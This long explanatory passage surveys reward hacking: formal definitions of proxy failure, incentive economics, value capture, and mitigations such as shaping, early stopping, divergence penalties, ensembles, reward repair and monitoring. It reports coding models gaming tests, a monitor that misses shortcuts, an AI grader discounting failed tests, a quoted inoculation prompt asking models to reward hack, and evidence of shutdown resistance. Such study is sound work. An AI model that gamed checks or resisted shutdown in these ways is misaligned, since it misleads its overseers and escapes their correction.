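This standard is too strict to be a practical test, as Skalse and colleagues largely accept. A proxy fails it if a misleading pair of policies exists, however unlikely training is to find them. For example, a dishwashing reward could fail because it gives a low score to a policy that would solve climate change. Skalse and colleagues point out that this hardly matters, since a robot is very unlikely to learn such a policy while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that later definitions could ignore small losses or account for how likely training is to find each policy.

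### Judging a proxy against ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also use correlation, but they measure it under a reference policy, which they call the base policy. They argue that designers usually imagine some range of ordinary behaviour and choose a reward that captures the goal within it. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is a short total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes.

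Let $\pi_0$ be the reference policy. A proxy $M$ is $r$-correlated with the goal $G$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{M-\bar M}{\sigma_M}\cdot\frac{G-\bar G}{\sigma_G}\right] = r > 0$$

The average covers the states and actions that $\pi_0$ visits, with later steps counting for less. $\bar M$ and $\bar G$ are the mean rewards under $\pi_0$, and $\sigma_M$ and $\sigma_G$ are their standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ that someone has optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy:

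$$J_G(\pi) < J_G(\pi_0)$$

A proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it does worse on the actual goal. In one traffic simulator, self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway speeds up, but cars on the ramps wait indefinitely, and the total commuting time becomes far longer than under normal driving.

Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that nobody would call proxies, such as the negative of the goal. Maximising that reward would certainly lower the goal, but not because a reasonable measure had gone wrong. Any positive $r$ meets the requirement, so a proxy that meets it can still be unsafe. Laidlaw and colleagues use the size of $r$ separately, to decide how far training may depart from the reference policy.

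The reference policy, which represents ordinary behaviour, is the baseline for true reward because a policy can fall short of the best possible result without anyone regretting the decision to optimise. If the optimised policy earns less true reward than this baseline, though, the designer might have done better to keep the ordinary behaviour.

This means that whether a change in behaviour counts as reward hacking depends on the reference policy. Suppose behaviour D is worth 2.5 instead of 0. If the reference policy chooses equally among A, B and C, its average value is 2, so switching to D is an improvement. If the reference policy chooses C 80 percent of the time and A and B 10 percent each, its average is 2.7, and the same switch is reward hacking. A developer who compares a trained system with a poor starting policy can therefore accept a proxy that they would reject if they used a better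 one.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) instead calls a proxy misspecified if maximising it achieves less of the goal than maximising the goal itself would. The table shows how each standard classifies the original proxy scores, using a reference policy that chooses A, B and C with equal probability.

| Standard | D is worth 0 | D is worth 2.5 |
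|---|---|---|
| Correlation among A, B and C | Passes | Passes |
| Unhackability | Fails | Fails |
| At least as good as the reference policy | Fails | Passes |
| As good as the best possible result | Fails | Fails |

Neth's balance conditions differ in the same way, since Minimal Balance concerns the best feasible state and Actual Balance concerns today's.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare an agent's results with what would happen if nobody deployed it. They call the value of that outcome the baseline value, and any result below it detrimental. But a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, so they add a much lower point, the orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A result is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value.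 If the baseline were 100 and the orthogonal value 0, a broken vase might leave the world at 99.9, while an agent that undid most of what people had built might leave it at 10. A developer deciding whether to risk an imperfect proxy would want to distinguish these outcomes, but neither unhackability nor the comparison with a reference policy does so.

### Whether the measure encourages the right actions

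Economists studying pay focus instead on the actions a measure encourages. George Baker showed in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) that a contract based on something other than the employer's objective generally gives imperfect incentives, even to a worker who does not mind risk. His *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes each performance measure by how much it distorts effort and how much risk it involves.

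Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a simple version. A worker puts effort $a_1$ into one task and $a_2$ into another. Apart from random noise, the value to the employer and the measured performance are

$$\text{value} = f_1a_1 + f_2a_2 \qquad\qquad \text{measure} = g_1a_1 + g_2a_2$$

The worker receives a salary plus a bonus of $b$ for each unit of the measure, and effort costs the worker $\tfrac12a_1^2 + \tfrac12a_2^2$. The worker then chooses $a_1 = bg_1$ and $a_2 = bg_2$, so effort follows what the measure rewards, whatever the employer values. The best bonus rate is

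$$b^* = \frac{f_1g_1 + f_2g_2}{g_1^2+g_2^2} = \frac{|f|}{|g|}\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the arrows $f = (f_1, f_2)$ and $g = (g_1, g_2)$. The ratio of their lengths only corrects for the units of the measure. The cosine, which Baker proposed as an index of alignment, is 1 when the measure rewards the tasks in the same proportions as the employer values them, and zero when paying for the measure achieves nothing useful. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that its square is the share of the best possible surplus that the employer and a risk-neutral worker can achieve. The surplus is the value produced minus the cost of the effort.

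Suppose a programmer's bonus depends on passing tests. The programmer can fix bugs, which is valuable, or fit the code to the tests, which is worthless, so $f = (1, 0)$. The best possible surplus is 0.5.

| Effect of fitting code to the tests | $g$ | $\cos^2\theta$ | Best bonus rate | Surplus at best rate | Surplus at a rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Raises the measure as much as fixing bugs | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
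| Raises it three times as much | (1, 3) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −4 |

A weak bonus helps somewhat even with the worst of these measures, but a strong one does harm. In this model, setting the bonus at twice the best rate eliminates the entire gain.

A trained model doesn't find effort tiring, so the bonus rates don't apply to it directly, but the angle does. A small training step in the direction that raises the proxy fastest also raises the goal if the angle is less than 90 degrees. This helps explain why proxies that are hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition often work well for a while. Their theorem covers every possible change of policy, while Baker's index covers only the change that the incentive produces. The angle can also change as the policy changes. Moving from A to B and then to C raises both the proxy and the goal, but moving from C to D lowers the goal.

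A measure can correlate highly with value and still be a poor basis for rewards, a point Gibbons credits Baker with clarifying. A division's earnings and its company's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both. But earnings reflect only short-term actions, so a manager paid for earnings will neglect the long term. A measure can also correlate weakly with value because of random noise and still reward exactly the right actions. This noise averages out over many attempts, unlike the errors behind the optimiser's curse, where one option keeps the same inflated score.

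The cosine is a reliable guide only if the tasks do not affect each other. Budde gives an example with $f = (1, 0)$ and $g = (1, 1)$ in which work on either task makes the other easier. The measure yields 75 percent of the best surplus, although the squared cosine is 50 percent. If each task instead makes the other harder to the same degree, the share falls to 25 percent. Budde concludes that a measure should be judged by whether the worker's resulting actions match the best ones, not by whether it resembles the goal.

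*Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004), a study of car-dealership managers' contracts, found that firms appeared to base the main bonus on the measure with the least risk, distortion and scope for manipulation, and to use other measures to balance it. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) shows in a model that firms do best to hire managers whose own preferences favour the poorly measured parts of the job, because the firm can then reward the well-measured parts strongly. Whether a measure is safe to reward may therefore depend on the agent.

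### Whose goal

All these standards take the goal as given. Marklund and colleagues define it as the designer's preferences and assume the designer could write them down with enough time. These choices make the mathematics possible, but many proxies affect people who had no part in designing them.

Even minimising total commuting time, the true goal in the traffic simulator, can favour some drivers over others. Holding ten cars on a ramp for 20 minutes each adds 200 minutes. If this saves 1,000 highway drivers one minute each, the total falls by 800 minutes. The ten drivers on the ramp might object, but the policy does not meet the definition of reward hacking because it improves the true goal.

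Suppose two people rank at least one pair of policies differently, and neither is indifferent to everything. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that only a trivial proxy, which scores all policies equally, can be unhackable for both. Any other proxy would have to rank all stochastic policies exactly as each person does, which is impossible because they disagree. A developer can combine the two goals in a weighted sum, but the weights then determine who loses when the goals conflict. The developer can check mathematically whether a proxy matches the weighted sum, but not whether the weights are fair.

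*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives examples of metrics that leave people out. In one, researchers searched medical records for factors that predict a later stroke. Several of the best predictors, including accidental injuries and colonoscopies, made no medical sense. The records showed a stroke only if the patient had seen a doctor, been given the right tests and received a billing code for it, so the model had largely learned to recognise people who use health care a lot. A hospital that relied on the model could overlook patients who cannot afford a doctor, even if the model predicted the records well.

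In the 2000s, English hospitals had targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some cancelled operations to move staff to the emergency department, which helped emergency patients but hurt those waiting for surgery. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90 percent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients surveyed said they had been seen within that time.

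One person's goals can also conflict. Technology companies often take clicks and viewing time as evidence of what users want. Thomas and Uminsky object that companies collect this evidence on sites they have designed to be addictive. They cite Zeynep Tufekci, a scholar of technology and society, who compares this to a school cafeteria that keeps serving more sweet, salty and fatty food because children like it. The children's choices do not show what they would want in a healthier setting.

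Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics, combining them with people's own accounts, and involving the people the system affects most. The law firm Clifford Chance, for example, stopped basing bonuses only on billable hours and used seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. Thomas and Uminsky advise against reducing such a list to one score. A manager can follow that advice by reading the list and making a judgement, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a single number, so its developers must choose how to weight the criteria. People's own accounts can help developers choose those weights and can reveal harm that none of the metrics covers.

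### When people adopt the measure as their goal

A proxy and a goal can also come together because the goal changes. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls one form of this value capture. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, defines it by three conditions:

1. Someone has values that are rich, subtle or not yet fully formed.
2. Their surroundings offer an explicit version of a value, usually simplified or expressed as a number.
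3. That version, unaltered, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

Nguyen describes a couple who wore step counters on a European holiday with a friend. The couple refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily targets. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. The counter gave them a clear number every day, and nothing comparable measured the rest of the holiday.

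Rankings of American law schools had a similar effect on applicants, according to sociologists whom Nguyen cites. Before the rankings, schools had different missions, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, most applicants seemed simply to want the highest-ranked school that would take them. Nguyen distinguishes these applicants, whose goals had changed, from the schools' administrators, who had to chase the rankings to keep donations and applicants even if their own values had not changed. The administrators faced a bad incentive of the kind Baker analysed.

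A person can use a simple target without value capture if they remain in control of it. Someone who wants to feel healthier might count steps for a few months, then consider whether it has helped and stop if it hasn't. People can lose this control without noticing. An academic may sincerely claim to value understanding but judge every article by its citations. Nguyen calls this application capture because the metric now determines how the person applies the value, even though their stated value hasn't changed.

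Value capture makes every test in this section less reliable. If a step counter's users come to care only about steps, the counter will look perfectly aligned in a survey of their goals, even if they have lost things they used to value. In Baker's terms, $f$ has turned to match $g$, so the angle between them is zero.

It is hard to explain why value capture is bad if people chose it. Many people buy step counters because they want the motivation, and everyone gets some values from others. Nguyen accepts both points and does not argue that value capture is always wrong, but objects that institutions design metrics to be easy to count and compare, so the values they offer are unlikely to suit a particular person. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, trying to advance up the standard scale of difficulty led to exhaustion and dread. Aiming for elegant, controlled movement instead made climbing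 enjoyable. Someone captured by the scale would have kept trying to climb harder routes.

One possible way to check a metric that people have already adopted is to look at how their lives go while they pursue it. Boredom, dread and injury are evidence against the metric, even if those people say it is what they want. This evidence is imperfect, since worthwhile projects can also be boring or painful, but it does not depend on the score.

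### Testing a password rule and a coding reward

Together, these ideas suggest four checks on a proposed proxy:

- Find the cheapest way to raise the score, and see how much it helps the goal.
- Identify the behaviour on which the proxy looked sound, and search for high scores outside it.
- Compare the optimised result with ordinary behaviour, using evidence other than the proxy.
- Find out who bears the costs, and ask them about more than the score.

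The easiest way to satisfy NIST's old password rule was to turn "password" into "Password1", which NIST estimated was 181 times harder to guess. An attacker who knows this habit needs to try only ten versions of each word, one for each digit, so the change helps, but about 18 times less than NIST estimated.

Whether the rule makes users safer depends on how the service uses the estimate. At NIST's lower security level, the estimates allowed 256 guesses for "password" and about 46,000 for "Password1". An attacker could therefore try 256 plain words without the rule, but about 4,600 words with it, each followed by every possible digit. Users who just capitalised the first letter and added a digit at the end would be worse off. If the service kept the limit at 256 guesses, the attacker could try only about 25 words this way, and the rule would help.

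The password rule looked sound partly because careful people added capitals by choice. Users have to remember the extra characters for every account, and the rule doesn't protect them from phishing.

Suppose a code patch earns one point if it passes every test. Fixing the bug may be the easiest way to earn the point when the bug is small but not when it is hard, so designers should examine the hardest tasks most closely. The tests probably looked sound when applied to the work of programmers who were trying to solve the problem and made only honest mistakes. To look for high scores outside that behaviour, designers could start by telling a model to pass the tests without fixing the bug, as Rajan did.

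Comparing the result with ordinary behaviour requires a measurement from before training, without which a developer cannot tell whether training left the model worse than it began. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the model's pass rate on the complete tests fell to 12 percent while its pass rate on the incomplete tests rose. This shows that the reward was hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. The result counts as reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense only if the starting model passed the complete tests more than 12 percent of the time.

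A bad patch can harm people who had nothing to do with the tests. The login patch in Rajan's audit, for example, would have looked like a success to the developer who ran the tests, but it would have made the service's users easier to attack.

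## Designing rewards around an imperfect measure

Developers often have to train on a reward they know is flawed because they have nothing better. Neth suggests a cautious approach called "chill optimization", which is to maximise the best available proxy, stop if the goal starts to decline, and then look for a better proxy. The developer doesn't need a measure of the goal but must be able to tell whether the goal is rising or falling, which Neth thinks is hard in general. The main techniques for training on an imperfect reward either aim to work without this knowledge or use extra resources to get it.

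### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping gives an agent hints when the real reward is sparse, but the extra points can mislead it. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that designers can add hints without changing which policy is best. In their method, potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might be higher nearer the finish. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it gets its usual reward plus

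$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes each later step count for less.

Suppose a boat is either at the start, with a potential of 0, or at a halfway buoy, with a potential of 10. Finishing from the buoy earns 20 points, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The table compares shaping with a plain bonus for reaching the buoy.

| Plan | Reward for finishing only | With 9 points per arrival at the buoy | With potential-based shaping |
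|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the finish | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Shuttle between start and buoy forever | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| Wait at the buoy forever | 0 | 9 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, shuttling to and from the buoy is the boat's best plan, much as circling was for the CoastRunners agent. With shaping, the boat gains 9 points when it reaches the buoy and loses 10 when it leaves. Because the loss comes a step later, it is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain.

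*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general proof. Over $T$ steps, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so shaping changes the total discounted reward by $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The first term approaches zero as the episode gets longer, and the second is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that if an episode can end, the potential must be zero in every final state. Otherwise, if the race could end at the buoy, the boat would keep its 9 points and do better to stop there whenever finishing earned less than 10. The choice of potential also affects how fast the agent learns. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of hint based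 on the agent's moves is safe in every environment.

Shaping preserves the original reward, including its flaws. If a coding model earns a point for passing incomplete tests, a shaped version will still reward code written to fit the tests. The method therefore suits goals that a designer can state but an agent rarely reaches, such as winning a race.

### Stopping before the goal falls

If the reward is flawed, a developer can stop training before the flaw does much harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to work out when to stop. Total reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, so the proxy and the goal each correspond to a direction in the space of these frequencies. The space has flat boundaries because the frequencies are limited. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until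 it reaches a boundary, then along the boundary in whichever direction still raises the proxy.

Training on an imperfect proxy can first raise the goal and then lower it. Let $x$ range from 0 to 1 and $y$ from 0 to 3, with $x + y$ as the proxy and $2x - y$ as the goal. Starting at (0, 0), training increases $x$ and $y$ equally until it reaches (1, 1), which raises the goal from 0 to 1. Because $x$ cannot increase further, training then increases only $y$ until it reaches (1, 3). This doubles the proxy from 2 to 4 but lowers the goal to −1.

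To use the stopping rule, the designer must state the largest plausible angle, $\theta$, between the proxy and the goal. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times its gain in open space. The angle in the example is about 72 degrees, which gives a threshold of 0.95. Along the wall, the proxy rises only 0.71 times as fast as before, so training stops at (1, 1), just before the goal starts to fall.

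The rule can also stop training too soon. The goal $2y - x$ makes the same angle with the proxy, but it would have risen from 1 to 5 along the wall. The angle alone does not distinguish the two goals, so the rule protects against the worse case.

Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments, rewards and settings. In 19.3 percent of them, optimising the proxy eventually lowered performance on the goal. They generated the rewards at random, so that figure doesn't estimate how often real rewards fail. Given the correct angle between the proxy and the true reward, the early-stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. About four-fifths of the experiments had no fall to prevent, so stopping early could only reduce the reward in those cases.

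If the designer sets the angle too large, the rule merely stops training earlier than necessary, but setting it too small can be as bad as having no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with a more expensive evaluation, such as expert judgement.

### Staying near trusted behaviour

A developer can also keep training but penalise policies that move far from the reference policy. The usual penalty on KL divergence guarantees little if the starting model's rewards have a heavy tail. Laidlaw and colleagues propose two changes to this penalty.

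Laidlaw and colleagues compare the states that policies reach as well as the actions they take. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin than usual at each step, so its actions look ordinary, but the small differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. The researchers prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in general. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, comparing actions alone is equivalent to comparing states as well, but they expect the two methods to diverge for language models that work over many turns.

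They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence. If $\mu_\pi$ is how often the new policy reaches each combination of state and action, and $\mu_0$ is how often the reference policy does, this is

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_0} - 1\right]$$

Chi-squared divergence penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference policy much more heavily than KL divergence does. If a policy does something once in a thousand steps that the reference policy does once in a million, and otherwise behaves the same, the KL divergence is only 0.006, but the chi-squared divergence is about 1.

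With this measure, they can guarantee a minimum change in the goal. Suppose the proxy and the goal have a correlation of $r$ under the reference policy, and the new policy raises the proxy by $m$ standard deviations. The goal then changes by at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(m - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

standard deviations. With $r = 0.8$ and $m = 1$, the goal must rise by at least 0.19 if the divergence is 2. If the divergence is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the goal may have fallen. The guarantee does not cover policies that do things the reference policy never does.

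Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks. The pandemic proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns, and the tomato-watering robot gets extra reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. For the chatbot, a larger reward model serves as the goal. These are the median results on the goal, where higher is better:

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on the goal |
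|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Training without a penalty did worse than the reference policy on every task. In the insulin task, most of the improvement came from comparing states as well as actions. Using chi-squared divergence added little there, but it mattered more in the tomato task. There is no result for training on the goal in the chatbot task because the larger reward model, which stood in for the goal, could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

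A penalty of this kind works poorly if the trusted behaviour is poor. In the insulin task, the chi-squared penalty achieved 86 percent of the improvement from training on the goal. In the pandemic task, it achieved only 11 percent, and the best penalty tested, a KL penalty on states alone, achieved 21 percent.

These results also depend on information a developer would not have, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths for each method and reported whichever did best on the goal. Their theory gives a recommended strength based on $r$, which a developer could estimate by having experts score a sample of ordinary behaviour.

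### Planning for several possible goals

A system can consider a range of goals the designer might have had instead of trusting one proxy. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the goal. Designers usually choose a reward that works in the particular situations they have in mind, so it is weaker evidence about what they want in other situations.

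Bayes' rule makes this precise. If the designer wrote proxy $M$ for a training environment $E$, the probability that the goal is $G$ is

$$P(G \mid M, E) \propto P(M \mid G, E)\,P(G)$$

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method assumes designers are more likely to choose a proxy if maximising it in the training environment achieves more of the goal. Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot on grass and gravel, and the reward never mentions ice. Ice did not affect behaviour in training, so the reward fits a designer who doesn't mind ice and one who wants the robot to avoid it equally well. If crossing a frozen pond would save 3 points but might lose 10, a robot that plans for the worst case will go round.

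The method relies on the proxy having worked in training. The CoastRunners score had already failed during training, so inferring the designer's goal from it would have been misleading. The method also needs a prior over goals, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that people may find it hard to provide one.

Developers of language models can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that this reduced reward hacking. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the fine-tuning that made them reward models. Even then, some reward hacking persisted because every member made similar errors.

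*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that when $n$ reward models are combined and share no bias, the shortfall from the best result shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so having four times as many models halves it. If the models all slightly favour long answers, adding more does not remove that preference. Combining their scores cautiously, such as by taking the lowest, helps when the models disagree. But disagreement may be a poor guide to which comparisons developers should ask people to make. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study in which choosing comparisons by ensemble uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random.

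Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every goal that has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy. They train the policy to do as well as possible on the worst of them. In the notation above, it maximises

$$r m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

This is also a lower bound on the improvement in the goal. With $r = 0.8$, $m = 1$ and a divergence of 2, it guarantees 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 from Laidlaw and colleagues' formula. Both bounds are positive exactly when $m$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The robust method can therefore guarantee a larger improvement, but only when the older formula already guarantees some.

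On the same five tasks, Liu and colleagues' policies did better in the worst case than those trained with the chi-squared penalty, and they were competitive on the actual goal. The older method was weaker partly because of how it trained the neural network that estimates how far a policy has strayed. When Liu and colleagues trained this network more thoroughly, the policies became more robust. On the chatbot task, an ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy.

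Preparing for every correlated goal can make a policy too cautious, so Liu and colleagues also tried a version that considers only weighted sums of known features. It did best when the worst-case goal used those features but less well when the goal depended on others. Both versions need a value for $r$, and Liu and colleagues chose values from 0.3 to 0.9 based on worst-case results. They acknowledge that it is unclear which worst case matters when the true correlation is unknown.

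### Correcting the measure as it fails

Developers can also use failures to improve the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first train a policy on a reward, $M$, written by a person. People then compare examples of that policy's behaviour with examples from a reference policy. A neural network learns a correction, $g$, from their choices, and the next round of training uses $M + g$ as the reward.

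The method changes the original reward as little as possible, keeping the correction $g$ close to zero for pairs the reward already ranked correctly. If the reward ranked a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the score of the worse behaviour rather than raise that of the better one. In the tomato task, a person would prefer a robot that waters a few plants to one that stands in the sprinkler, so the correction would reduce the reward for standing in the sprinkler.

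Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this method on all of Laidlaw and colleagues' tasks except the chatbot. With the numbers of comparisons they tried, it matched or outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and staying near the reference policy. It also improved on the reference policy in every task. The reference policy only has to provide a useful contrast, and even a randomly initialised one worked.

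The researchers simulated all the human choices in these experiments using the true reward, with some random error. A real person would have to compare complete records of behaviour, which in the insulin task are 5,760 steps long. The repaired reward can also fail under further optimisation. In the insulin task, training on it for longer eventually made the results worse.

For coding models, developers can keep some tests out of the reward and use them only to check progress. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, a complete set of tests revealed the decline while the model's reward was still rising. Such tests take a lot of work to write, and they become part of the target if developers train on them.

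*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's language model group, the Qwen Team, argues that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve. An ideal check would be practical to run at the scale of training, reflect what people want and be hard to game. Unit tests are easy to run at that scale and fairly hard to game, but they cover little of what people want. AI judges cover more but are easier to game, and human experts cannot review enough work.

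The Qwen Team added a monitor that looked for suspicious actions, such as searching for the official fix, and reduced the reward when it found them. An AI reviewer regularly studied recent attempts and added new shortcuts to the monitor's list of suspicious actions. The table shows the average results on three sets of coding tasks.

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor | 40.22% | 60.53% |
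| Passed and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Total passed | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell, so a developer who looked only at that would have rejected the monitor. But the monitor also determines which passes count as clean. A shortcut it misses counts as honest work, so training rewards the model for finding such shortcuts. The regular reviews reduce this problem, but they rely on another AI system to notice the shortcuts the monitor missed.

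Checking the work itself is also difficult. For large programs written from scratch, the Qwen Team used an AI evaluator to choose the best of up to four versions. At first it often read the code without running it. Later it sometimes repaired the program before grading it, or gave reasons to discount failed tests. Better instructions raised its accuracy from 57.9 to 67.4 percent, but even more detailed instructions lowered it to 59.6 percent. The evaluator was counted as correct when it chose the version that scored best on the original project's tests, so its accuracy was also measured with a proxy.

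Users can judge whether a program does what they need. The Qwen Team had a language model classify 535,737 exchanges between software engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 20 percent of the users' messages were negative. Only 3.5 percent were positive, because satisfied users usually moved on to the next request. On one internal test, the success rate was 28.1 percent after training on these reactions, compared with 14.8 percent after ordinary imitation training.

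Inoculation prompting leaves the flawed reward in place but is meant to limit what the model learns from it. During training, developers tell the model that cheating is acceptable, or even ask for it. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". Developers hope the model will associate cheating with the instruction and behave normally without it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly all the time with such a prompt and almost never after the researchers removed it. Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude models, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). The paper also cites evidence that the technique only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Similar wording can trigger the bad behaviour later, even in a sentence that means the opposite. Rogero adds that researchers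 do not understand well why the technique works.

### Finding out whether the goal is improving

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that changing the proxy over time can lead to the best feasible state. The proxy must always include the features that currently add the most and the least to the goal per unit of resource, while all other features stay constant. Optimisation then moves resources from the feature that adds the least to the one that adds the most. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on the goal, and that anyone who could do this would have little need for a proxy.

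Neth also rejects avoiding proxies by requiring a system's preferences to be consistent. Decision theory shows that a system with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising some measure of value, but that measure could be one people would hate.

Early stopping, penalties and Liu and colleagues' method rely on an advance estimate of how closely the proxy matches the goal, because they do not track the goal during training. Performance suffers if that estimate is cautious, and an optimistic estimate can remove the protection. Inverse reward design and ensembles can show where candidate goals conflict, but not which one is right, and they give no warning if all the candidates share the same error.

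Reward repair, separate tests and user feedback provide evidence about the goal, but developers need more of it to detect smaller declines. For example, experts could review a random sample of patches from before and after a period of training. If the share of correct patches falls from 49 to 12 percent, as it did in Beigi and colleagues' experiment, they need about 20 patches from each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. For the same chance of detecting a fall from 49 to 44 percent, they need about 1,600 from each. Developers who review only small samples may therefore miss the start of a decline.

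When performance on the goal falls, the cause may be outside events rather than the proxy. Running the reference policy under the same conditions helps to separate the two, because outside events then affect both policies. Reward repair already includes such a comparison. Stopping also requires a system that developers can switch off. Neth notes some evidence that language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

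Delayed harm is harder to detect, because a comparison covers only what happens while it is running. The faulty login patch from Rajan's audit, for example, might do no visible damage until long after the model has received its reward.
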